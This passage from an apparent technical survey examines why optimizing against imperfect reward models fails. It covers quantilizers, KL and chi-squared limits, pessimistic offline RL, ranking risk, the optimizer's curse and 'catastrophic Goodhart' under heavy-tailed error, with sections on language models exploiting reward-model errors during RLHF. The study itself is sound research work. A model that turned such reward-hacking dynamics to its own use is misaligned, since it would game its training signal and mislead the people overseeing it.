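KL = E_π [log(π(x)/μ(x))]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The matching bound comes from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For every λ > 0 (a free parameter here, unrelated to the threshold above),

E_π [f̂ − f] ≤ (KL + log E_μ [exp(λ(f̂ − f))]) / λ

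The exponential weights large overestimates very heavily. If the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ bounds the expected overestimate by σ√(2·KL). With σ = 0.1 and a KL of 10 nats, the expected overestimate is at most 0.45. Mroueh proves a bound of this form for the gain in reward and shows how it carries over from a proxy to the true reward. If the error is heavy-tailed, the exponential average can be infinite, and the inequality then doesn't limit the overestimate.

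For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Several papers treated the KL formula for best-of-n as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, best-of-n approaches certainty of returning the better one as n grows. The KL therefore approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate if every answer is rare enough that n draws seldom repeat one. In the catalogue, it gives 3.6 nats for n = 100, and a bound by Beirami and colleagues puts the true figure within 0.02 of that.

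The logarithm can make strong optimization look mild. OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats would take an n of about 60,000. That is roughly the point where reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization began to lower the true objective. In the catalogue, the best of 60,000 is the faulty design in about 6% of runs, which gives an expected loss of 58.

The three kinds of limit can give very different results. A 1% quantilizer has a largest density ratio and an average density ratio of 100, and a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The table gives the expected loss from the faulty design if the optimizer maximizes the expected rating under only one of these limits. In the last column, the model rates the faulty design 1,000 instead of 1, while the design's true value stays at −999.

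| What the limit applies to | Error measure in the bound | Loss if the rating is 1 | Loss if the rating is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio: 100 | Average error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average density ratio: 100 | Root-mean-square error | 0.15 | 10 |
| KL: 4.6 nats | Exponential average of the error | 0.27 | 380 |

The optimizer gives the faulty design as much probability as the limit allows when the design's rating is 1,000. The maximum is 0.01% with the limit on the largest ratio, 1% with the limit on the average ratio and 38% with the KL limit.

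The order reverses if the errors are small and evenly spread. Suppose the model overestimates every design by 0.001. The largest-ratio bound for the 1% quantilizer is still 0.1, but the chi-squared bound is 0.01, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound is 0.001, which is exact. KL limits can therefore give tighter bounds, but using them requires much more information about the largest errors.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL penalties are too weak for training on a fixed set of human preferences. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, training with a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11. Raising β is not always enough. The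 paper includes an example in which a common KL-based training method either exploits errors or is too cautious at every value of β.

The advantage may be smaller when developers collect new feedback during training. For that case, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds for any divergence in a broad family. This regret includes the penalty for departing from μ, and the proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

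### What the reference distribution must contain

All these bounds multiply the error or risk that μ already has, so μ must be safe to begin with. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. The comparison fails if many apples are rotten and the rotten ones look the best. Suppose 10,000 of the million designs had the hidden fault and the model rated them all at the top. The 1% quantilizer would then pick a faulty design every time. The theorem would still hold, because the average error would be 10 and the bound 1,000.

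The base distribution also has to contain good options with a reasonable probability. If it is drawn from human behavior, which seems a natural choice, a very accurate predictor of one engineer would put nearly all the probability on a single design, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Using proposals from many people, or varying the ideas they start from, adds better options, but also more options that nobody has tested.

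Another objection is that an agent asked only to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI replies that a quantilizer need not do this if such delegation is very unusual under μ. If people would build a maximizer once in a million cases, a 1% quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000, though this is reassuring only if the one-in-a-million estimate is right.

### Choosing q

Someone has to set q, and Demski and Garrabrant ask how to estimate the expected error or select an acceptable level of risk. For the catalogue, the answer is a short calculation. The expected true value of the quantilizer's choice is about

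1 − q/2 − 0.001/q

which is highest at q = 4.5%, where it is 0.955. At q = 0.1% it falls to about zero, which is worse than drawing at random.

The calculation requires the average error, which is hard to measure when the fault is rare. If the engineer tested 1,000 random designs, there would be a 99.9% chance of missing the faulty one and measuring an error of exactly zero. The best q under the formula would then be the smallest possible one, which makes the quantilizer a maximizer. If μ describes what people already do, accident records may give a better estimate than a test sample because they cover far more cases.

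An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the effect of q. A language model gives three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Sampling from the language model averages a true value of 0.743, while a maximizer picks the third answer, which has a true value of 0.4. A quantilizer with q = 50% would average 0.88. With q = 2%, it would pick the third answer every time, as the maximizer does.

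### Repeated decisions

If an agent quantilizes again at every step, the limits for each step multiply. After three decisions by a 1% quantilizer, a particular sequence can be up to 100³, or a million, times more likely than under μ. This matters when the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as mixing three chemicals that are safe separately but explode together. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

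If each decision has its own separate error, the losses only add up. For three independent choices from the catalogue, the expected total loss is at most 0.3. If choices can be harmful in combination, the agent can quantilize over complete plans by drawing whole sequences from μ and choosing at random among the top 1%. The density ratio then stays at 100 however long the plan is, but good complete plans must be common enough in μ for the agent to find them.

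In a Markov decision process, the limit can apply to states instead. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

average reward − η × (largest density ratio over states)

where the density ratio compares how often the policy and a reference policy visit a state, and η is the largest average hidden penalty that the designer expects under the reference policy. A computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the process. The guarantee assumes that the hidden penalty depends only on the current state, so it covers dangerous combinations only if the state records what the agent has already done.

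### The bit-limit objection

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is only a maximizer with a limit on the length of its output. A string of n bits can describe about 2ⁿ strategies, so the best of them makes up a share of about 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with a q of that size or smaller will do at least as well. Conversely, if a program lists strategies in a pseudo-random order, one from the top 2⁻ⁿ should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries, so a maximizer can specify it with n bits plus a constant. By this measure, a 1% quantilizer corresponds to about seven bits. On this view, anyone who doubts that an output limit can contain a powerful AI should doubt quantilizers too.

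The argument shows that the maximizer and the quantilizer can reach similar ratings, but their losses can still be very different. Suppose the faulty design is number 7 in the catalogue. A maximizer that can output only seven bits will pick it every time and lose about 1,000, while the quantilizer's chance of picking it stays at one in 10,000 whatever the design's number. The objection is much stronger if μ is a distribution over random computer programs, because there is little reason to expect a small average error under that distribution.

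## Third view: accuracy is needed only at certain points

The proof of the 2ε bound uses the model's error at only two options, the best one (x*) and the chosen one (x̂). Since the rating of x̂ is at least as high as that of x*,

regret ≤ [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

If the baker's formula underestimates the best recipe by at most one point and overestimates the chosen one by at most one point, the regret is at most two points, however wrong the formula is about the other 998. But nobody knows in advance which recipe is best, and the formula's errors affect which one is chosen.

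Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derived a bound that does not require knowing which option the optimizer will choose:

regret ≤ min over x of [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the model does not underestimate much. The second is the largest overestimate anywhere. If the baker's best recipe earns 80, the highest rating is 90 and the largest overestimate is 40, the bound is −10 + 40 = 30. The baker loses exactly this much by choosing a hot-oven loaf, while the uniform bound was 80.

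### One-sided conditions

The 3ε bound in the 2018 forum post on slightly wrong rewards also limits the two kinds of error separately. It requires the estimated reward R̂ to be, on average, at most ε too low over the states and actions that the best policy π* visits, and at most ε too high over those that the chosen policy π̂ visits. The post therefore recommends guessing low when information is lacking.

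The policy π* need not be optimal. With any other policy in its place, the bound limits how much worse π̂ can be than that policy. The post uses this to sketch a procedure with a human as the comparison, while calling the proposal very flawed:

1. Collect examples of human behavior with their true rewards, and fit R̂ so that it does not underestimate them.
2. Find the policy π̂ that maximizes R̂.
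3. Record what π̂ does, without measuring any true rewards.
4. Add more human examples. Then lower R̂ on everything π̂ did, without underestimating the human examples.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the procedure ends with all the conditions met, π̂ is at most 3ε worse than the human and may be much better. The weakness is that step 4 lowers the reward for new behavior even when the estimate was right. For example, it lowers the rating of an excellent recipe that nobody has baked. If the model is flexible enough to lower each recipe's rating separately, the search ends at a recipe people have already baked. A less flexible model can't lower a new recipe's rating without also lowering the ratings of similar known recipes, so some new recipes keep high ratings, but those ratings may be wrong.

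Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, built a working method on a similar principle, for designs such as proteins and robot bodies. During training, they start from known designs and take 50 steps uphill on the current model, which tends to lead to designs that the model overestimates. They then adjust the model to minimize

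½ × (mean squared error on the data) + α × (mean rating of the designs found by search − mean rating of the known designs)

The second part lowers the ratings of the designs that the search found and raises the ratings of the known designs, which would otherwise fall too. The final search starts from the best known design and again takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has lowered the ratings.

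Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that such a model does not overestimate designs close to the data, but the guarantee does not cover designs farther away. If α is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the data. Tuning α for each task is hard without new measurements, so the researchers instead fix the largest allowed difference between the two mean ratings. Because this limits only the means, the model can still badly overrate a design that the training searches seldom reach.

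### Subtracting the margin of error

Pessimism can also take the form of an explicit penalty. Suppose that for every option x we know a margin of error Γ(x), so that |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ Γ(x). A pessimistic optimizer chooses the x̂ that maximizes f̂(x) − Γ(x), which is a lower bound on the true value. Then

f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − Γ(x̂), because the margin holds at x̂

f̂(x̂) − Γ(x̂) ≥ f̂(x*) − Γ(x*), because x̂ has the highest lower bound

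f̂(x*) − Γ(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2Γ(x*), because the margin holds at x*

So the regret is at most 2Γ(x*). This bound depends only on the margin at x*, not on the margin at the chosen option.

Suppose the baker sets Γ at 1 for ordinary ovens and 45 for very hot ones. The lower bound is then 90 − 45 = 45 for the hot-oven loaves and at least 78 for the best recipe. The baker loses at most 2 points, although the uniform error is still 40. If the best recipe used a very hot oven, the guarantee would only limit the loss to 90 points, which is useless. But the three lines also work with any other option in place of x*, so the baker's choice earns at least f(x) − 2Γ(x) for every recipe x. If one loaf is known to earn exactly 79, the pessimistic choice earns at least 79. The 2ε bound alone would not rule out replacing that loaf with a worse one.

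### Offline reinforcement learning

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) applies this argument to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn from a fixed record, such as past medical treatments, without trying anything new. In the paper's simplest case, the agent chooses among actions that the record covers unequally.

For example, suppose one action has a true average reward of 1 and appears 10,000 times in the record, while a hundred others have a true average of 0 and appear once each. Single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the hundred single results will typically be about 2.5, so an agent that picks the highest observed average will almost always pick one of these worthless actions, even if the record included another million trials of the good one.

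Now let Γ be four standard errors, which is 0.04 for the well-tested action and 4 for each of the others. The well-tested action has a lower bound of about 0.96. For its own lower bound to exceed that, a worthless action would need a single result of nearly 5, which happens less than once in 20,000 records.

For tasks with many steps, the agent works backward from the last step and subtracts Γ from the estimated value of each action before choosing. Jin and colleagues prove that its regret is at most

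2 × (expected sum of Γ along the path of the optimal policy)

The record therefore has to cover only the situations that the optimal policy meets. They also give a formula for Γ when rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features, φ:

Γ = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

Here the matrix Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space, and β is a constant that grows with the number of features and steps. If each feature marks one state-action pair, Γ for a pair is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data. With K recorded runs that cover the optimal path well enough, the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

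### Where the margin comes from

The proof requires the bound Γ to hold at x̂, which could be any option, so in practice Γ has to hold everywhere. This is still a much weaker requirement than uniform accuracy, because Γ can be very large where data are scarce, and the model can be wrong there as long as Γ covers the possible error.

For a neural network, even that is difficult. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a similar bound, assuming that Γ holds for every state and action. It proposes to obtain Γ from an ensemble, by training several networks on different resamples of the data and using their disagreement as the margin. But the networks can agree and all be wrong. If the baker fits ten formulas to loaves from ordinary ovens, all ten may predict about 90 for a hot oven. The margin there would be about 1, so the pessimistic baker would still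 burn the bread.

Maximizing f̂ − Γ is itself a search, and it favors options for which Γ is too small. If the overestimate can exceed Γ by up to δ, the first line of the proof is weaker by δ and the bound becomes 2Γ(x*) + δ. With Γ = 1 everywhere, δ is 39 because of the hot-oven loaves, so the baker could lose up to 41 points.

A penalty for departing from the behavior in the data, similar to the limits in the second view, requires no learned margin. Buckman and colleagues show that it amounts to pessimism with a very crude Γ. But such a method may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

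Another compromise is to subtract only a fraction α of the margin. The bound that Buckman and colleagues prove for this is, for any good policy,

its shortfall from the best + (1 + α) × its own margin + (1 − α) × the largest margin of any policy

If an optimal policy has a margin of 1 and the largest margin is 40, the bound is 41 without pessimism, 21.5 with half the penalty and 2 with the full penalty. They say that the best α generally lies between the extremes, even though this bound never gets worse as α rises. This is probably because margins that hold with high probability are usually much larger than the actual errors, so the full penalty can exclude good options.

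### Accuracy along the search path

Qian and colleagues start from proofs that a model can be accurate on average and still say nothing useful about the best options. Their alternative is to require accuracy only at the options that the optimizer evaluates. They call a class of problems algorithm-dependent learnable for an optimizer A if a learning method can turn a reasonable number of samples (polynomial in the size of the problem) into a model f̂ for which, with high probability,

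(1 − β) · f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + β) · f(x) for every x that A evaluates when it runs on f̂

For an optimizer that follows slopes, the condition is that the model's gradient is within ζ of the true gradient at every point where the optimizer computes it.

One of their theorems concerns gradient descent. Here f is a cost to minimize, and it must be convex. The options form a convex region of diameter D, and the true gradient is never longer than G. The optimizer takes steps of size η against the model's gradient and returns to the nearest point of the region whenever a step leads outside. After computing gradients at T positions, it outputs the average position. With η = D/((G + ζ)√T), the cost of that position exceeds the minimum by at most

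(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

The proof follows the distance to the best point, x*. Let g_t be the model's gradient at position x_t. Returning to the region never increases the distance to x*, so

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − 2η g_t·(x_t − x*) + η²‖g_t‖²

Because f is convex, the true gradient multiplied by x_t − x* is at least f(x_t) − f(x*). The model's gradient differs from the true one by at most ζ, and the distance is at most D, so

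g_t·(x_t − x*) ≥ f(x_t) − f(x*) − ζD

The length of g_t is at most G + ζ. Putting these together and summing over all T steps cancels every distance except the first and the last, which leaves

average of f(x_t) − f(x*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ζD + η(G + ζ)²/2

Inserting η gives the bound. Convexity also ensures that the cost of the average position is at most the average cost.

With D and G equal to 1, ζ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the excess cost is at most 0.0201. More steps shrink only the first term of this bound, so the bound never falls below 0.01. The model itself need not be convex, and it can be completely wrong away from the path.

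Accurate gradients can be harder to obtain than accurate values, though. In the earlier example of a machine with a million dials, the model was never off by more than 0.025, but it was flat where the true function had a slope. D is 1,000 and ζ is 0.001, so ζD is 1, the whole range of the function. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the search will succeed, and it does fail.

Another theorem covers greedy selection, in which an optimizer builds a set of k items by repeatedly adding the one that raises the total value most. If extra items never lower the value but bring diminishing returns, greedy selection with exact values achieves at least 63% of the best possible value for k = 100. By Qian and colleagues' formula, a 1% error along the path lowers that guarantee to 31%. For k = 10, the guarantee falls only from 65% to 59%. The loss is greater for larger k because the optimizer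 compares whole sets, and 1% of a large set's value can be more than one item adds. The path includes every set the optimizer evaluates, even those it rejects. Choosing 10 items out of 1,000 means evaluating 9,955 sets, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²³ possible ones.

One objection is that the definition is circular, because the path depends on the model. Nobody knows where the model must be accurate until after fitting it, and refitting it changes the path. Qian and colleagues work around this by constructing artificial paths from past data. Each path links 64 known designs, mostly by short steps to designs that score nearly as well as the best so far or better. The paths favor directions in which an ensemble of models predicts improvement. A generative model learns from these paths and proposes new designs. *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) instead fits many smooth functions to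 the data, takes low- and high-scoring designs from each, and trains a model to get from the low-scoring designs to the high-scoring ones. Neither method establishes that the model is accurate where the search goes. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the link between their theorems and their method as "motivational rather than a formal implication".

### Measuring what the optimizer picks

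The circularity is much less of a problem if new measurements are possible. The baker can bake the recipe that the formula rates highest, add the customers' mark to the data, refit the formula and repeat. Each loaf tests f̂(x̂) − f(x̂), one of the two errors that determine the regret. Once a loaf comes out within a point of its forecast, the regret is at most one point plus the amount by which the formula underestimates the best recipe. As long as refitting creates no new overestimates, the baker burns at most ten loaves, and perhaps only one if the formula generalizes from it to the other nine.

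Testing only the top-rated recipe never corrects an underestimate of the best one, because the baker has no reason to bake it. The usual remedy is optimism, which means choosing the x̂ that maximizes f̂(x) + Γ(x). The three-line argument then runs in the other direction:

f(x*) ≤ f̂(x*) + Γ(x*) ≤ f̂(x̂) + Γ(x̂) ≤ f(x̂) + 2Γ(x̂)

The regret is now at most twice the margin at the chosen option, and measuring that option shrinks its margin. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is this kind of exploration bonus with the sign reversed. Whether to add or subtract Γ therefore depends on whether the choice is an experiment or a final decision.

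Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose each new experiment, also gathers data as it searches. According to Dao and colleagues, such methods have proven guarantees as the amount of data grows without limit, but are impractical when each experiment is expensive. Trabucco and colleagues note that new data are expensive to collect for proteins and dangerous to collect for aircraft. An optimistic search also deliberately tries options whose value is uncertain, so it is suitable only where failures are acceptable.

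### Correct ordering

An optimizer that picks the highest rating uses only the order of the ratings. If the baker's formula gave every recipe 1,000 points too many, the uniform error would be 1,000 and the choice would still be perfect. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, therefore propose to measure a model by its ranking risk. They call an option near-optimal if its true value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The ranking risk is

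P[f̂(x) ≤ f̂(x′)]

where x is a random near-optimal option and x′ is a random option from the rest. It is the probability that the model fails to put the better of the two first.

The ranking risk is an average over pairs, so it has the same weakness as average error. In the catalogue of a million designs, one design has a hidden fault and the highest rating. With a tolerance of 0.01, about 10,000 designs are near-optimal and 990,000 are not. The model misorders a pair only if x′ is the faulty design, so the ranking risk is about one in 990,000, but a maximizer still picks the faulty design and loses 1,000. Ruling this out would require a ranking risk below one in 990,000, because any bad design at the top of the list outranks every near-optimal one.

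Lyu and colleagues argue that training a model to order pairs correctly gives better guarantees than the usual method of minimizing squared error. Suppose every near-optimal option is better than every other option by at least a gap g. To misorder two of them, the model must be off by at least g/2 on one or the other. From this they derive, for a model trained on squared error,

ranking risk ≤ (8/g²) × (training error + complexity + sampling error)

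The complexity term reflects how easily the type of model can fit noise. For a model trained on pairs, they prove

ranking risk ≤ training ranking loss + complexity + sampling error + Δ

where Δ is the mismatch between the pairs in the training data and the pairs that define the ranking risk. With g = 0.1, the factor 8/g² is 800, so a small squared error guarantees little. In the catalogue, designs on either side of the cutoff differ by about a millionth, and the factor is eight trillion.

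However, the two bounds are not directly comparable, because the proof for squared error assumes that half the training data come from near-optimal options and half from the rest. This assumption leaves out the mismatch that appears as Δ in the other bound. Real data sets seldom contain so many near-optimal options, so the squared-error bound would need a mismatch term for them too. A looser upper bound also does not prove that a method performs worse.

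The experiments are better evidence for ranking. Lyu and colleagues trained models of a two-input function on the worst 60% of the points. Their ranking method had a lower ranking risk than squared-error regression at every distance from the data that they tested. In 90% of the method's pairs, one design comes from the top 20% of past designs and the other from the rest. In the remaining 10%, both come from the top 20%. The method also beat a ranking method that used pairs from the whole data set, so part of its advantage came from the choice of pairs.

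This choice of pairs is meant to reduce Δ. For smooth ranking losses, Lyu and colleagues bound Δ by a constant times how far the training distribution must be moved to become the target distribution. They then bound part of this distance by the average distance from near-optimal designs to the data, plus a term for the spread of the data. They describe the spread term as typically small, but their proof sets it equal to the full diameter of the data region, so the bound can be too large to be useful even if good designs lie close to known ones.

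Ranking still needs data that covers good options. The top 20% of past designs may all be mediocre, and reweighting them cannot teach the model what distinguishes a mediocre design from an excellent one. In the two-input test, the ranking risk rose with distance from the data for every method. Pessimism also needs coverage, but when coverage is lacking, a valid margin of error still steers the optimizer back to a well-known option. A ranking model has no such margin. Lyu and colleagues suggest that methods that can decline to propose a design may be better in high-risk settings.

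## Fourth view: the shape of the error matters more than its size

Uniform accuracy, average accuracy and accuracy at certain points all limit the size of some error. Normally distributed error has no upper limit, so a large enough search will find an overestimate of any given size. The fourth view is that optimization can be safe even then, if extreme errors are rare enough compared with extreme values.

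### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased model overrates the option that an optimizer picks. Suppose every rating is right on average, so that E[f̂(x)] = f(x) for each x. Then

E[f̂(x̂)] = E[max f̂(x)] ≥ max E[f̂(x)] = f(x*) ≥ E[f(x̂)]

The first inequality is Jensen's: the maximum is a convex function, so the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value and take the top one. Overestimating an option's value makes it more likely to be chosen, so the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high.

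*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their examples. If all options are equally good and the errors are independent standard normals, the best-rated of three options is overestimated by 0.85 on average, and the best-rated of ten by 1.54. With a million options, the average overestimate is about 4.9.

The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the best option gets the highest rating 73% of the time. (The original paper had 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding an error in their simulation.) The curse also weakens when the options share part of their error, because a shared error shifts every rating equally.

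The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the curse affects the forecast and need not make the decision bad. With a million equally good options, the winner falls 4.9 short of its estimate, but the regret is zero. To correct the forecast, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior probabilities.

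### Normal error

Now suppose the options differ in value. A random option's rating is V + Z, where V is its true value and Z is the model's error. Suppose V and Z are independent and both standard normal. Since they have the same distribution, they contribute equally on average to a rating of t, so an option with that rating is worth t/2 on average.

The ratings have a standard deviation of √2, so the best-rated of a million options has a rating of about 4.9 × √2 = 6.9. Its true value is about 3.4, or about half its rating. A random option is worth 0 on average and the truly best one about 4.9, so the optimizer still gets 71% of the possible gain.

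A larger error reduces the gain without reversing it. If the error has a standard deviation of σ, the best-rated of a million options has an expected value of about 4.9/√(1 + σ²), which is 1.5 for σ = 3. Searching more options always raises the expected value, but slowly. With σ = 1, going from a million options to a trillion raises it from 3.4 to 5.0.

### Heavy-tailed error

Suppose the error instead follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 1. Its average absolute size is 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the normal error. But an error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 options, compared with less than once in 10²³ for the normal distribution. The table gives the expected true value of the top-rated option.

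| Options compared | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed error, the value of the best-rated option peaks at about 1.34 when there are about 40 options. As more options are added, it falls back toward 0, the value of a random choice. With a million options, the best-rated one has a rating of about 81, nearly all of which is error.

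For example, an option worth 1 needs an error of 19 to reach a rating of 20, while an option worth −1 needs an error of 21. Under the normal distribution, the smaller error is more than 10¹⁷ times as likely, so a high rating is strong evidence of high value. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, it is only 1.35 times as likely, and for a rating of 1,000, the smaller error is only 0.6% more likely.

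Heavy-tailed error does less harm if the value is heavy-tailed too. If V and Z had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the expected value would still be t/2 by the symmetry argument. About half of the very highly rated options would be excellent, and the rest would be rated highly almost entirely because of error.

### The tail theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this, developed from the earlier post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* Their optimizer picks at random among all options with a rating of at least t, and a higher t means stronger optimization. The theorem has three conditions:

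- V and Z are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- Z is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one huge error nearly always accounts for a huge sum.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of Z by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(Z > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

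Then, as t grows,

E[V | V + Z ≥ t] → E[V]

The left side is a weighted average of v, where the weight on each value is proportional to its probability density times P(Z > t − v), the chance that the error exceeds the gap between v and t. The proof splits the values of v into four ranges, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t.

1. Between −h and h, the tail of Z is so flat that P(Z > t − v) is almost the same for every v. The weights are then nearly those of the original distribution, so the average is close to E[V].
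2. Below −h, both the low value and the extra error needed to offset it are improbable.
3. Between h and t − h, value and error would both have to be fairly large, which is less likely than one huge error.
4. Above t − h, the value alone nearly reaches the threshold. Such values are about as large as t, but they are rarer than equally large errors by more than a factor of t, so their contribution vanishes.

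Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, although the optimizer only ends up doing no better than average. If the error is independent of an option's true value, the optimizer can't do worse than average, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one.

They also prove a converse. If P(Z > t + 1)/P(Z > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal error, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as t rises, whatever the shape of V's tail.

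Exponential tails fall between the two theorems. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the three cases for best-of-n sampling when the value is bounded. As n grows, the average value of the chosen answer approaches the maximum if the error is normal, returns to the original average if the error is heavy-tailed, and levels off in between if the error is Laplace, which has exponential tails. For example, if half of all answers are right and the ratings have Laplace error with a scale equal to the gap in value between right and wrong answers, best-of-n raises the share of right answers to at most 73%.

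### KL penalties

A limit on KL divergence does not prevent the problem when the error is heavy-tailed, because the exponential average in its guarantee is then infinite. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the ratings under the reference distribution are heavy-tailed, then for any target rating and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average rating above the target and a KL below the limit.

The construction moves a little probability to options rated above a high level t, so that their total probability is c/t. This raises the average rating by at least about c. The cost in KL is roughly

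(c/t) · log(1/P(rating > t))

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero.

In the Student's t example, giving options rated above 10,000 a total probability of one in 1,000 raises the average rating by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Giving options rated above a million a total probability of one in 100,000 raises it by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the error were normal, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the average rating by at most 0.3. The average true value hardly changes in any of these cases, because V is light-tailed and the KL divergence is tiny.

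The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an optimizer with a fixed KL penalty would more likely let both the rating and the KL grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold the KL near a target. Once the rating is large, the easiest way to raise it further may be to make rare errors more extreme while letting ordinary quality decline. They also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent, the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

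Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as order 1. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average density ratio, and higher orders penalize large ratios more. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence above order 1 limits the gain in rating for a broad class of heavy tails, those that shrink like exp(−tᶿ) with θ between 0 and 1.

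To test this, they trained a small language model against a reward model whose scores they had raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true value. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and leveled off. Part of the difference may be that the Rényi penalties were stricter, because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases and every penalty had the same weight.

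Raising scores to a power also leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n would choose the same answers. Tails created by stretching the scale therefore harm only methods that use the size of the ratings, and undoing the stretch removes the tails. Developers can also clip ratings, as researchers do with score changes in Atari games. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a large one.

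### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, measure the same effect by the correlation between rating and true value among the options in the top fraction α by rating. If this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, further optimization becomes useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. If it becomes negative, further optimization does harm, which they call the strong form.

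When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential error makes the correlation exactly zero beyond a certain point, and the expected value stays flat. Power-law error makes the correlation negative. When value and error are both normal, the correlation goes to zero, but only in proportion to 1/√(log(1/α)). When both follow power laws, the correlation approaches 1 if the value has the heavier tail and turns negative if the error does.

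The sign is negative because, when errors follow a power law, those that pass a higher threshold typically exceed it by more. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, so the poor options that get there tend to have the highest ratings.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from this that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of options than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between rating and value. For ρ = 0.99 this limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict in some cases. In one of their examples, where value and error both follow power laws, the harm began only at about one option in four million, but the rule put the limit at one in 256.

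They also simulated a recommender system whose designers misjudge how strongly past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. This is a weak test of how common the problem is, because the formula for satisfaction gives an enormous bonus for a near-perfect match, which tends to produce extreme scores.

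### Error that depends on the value

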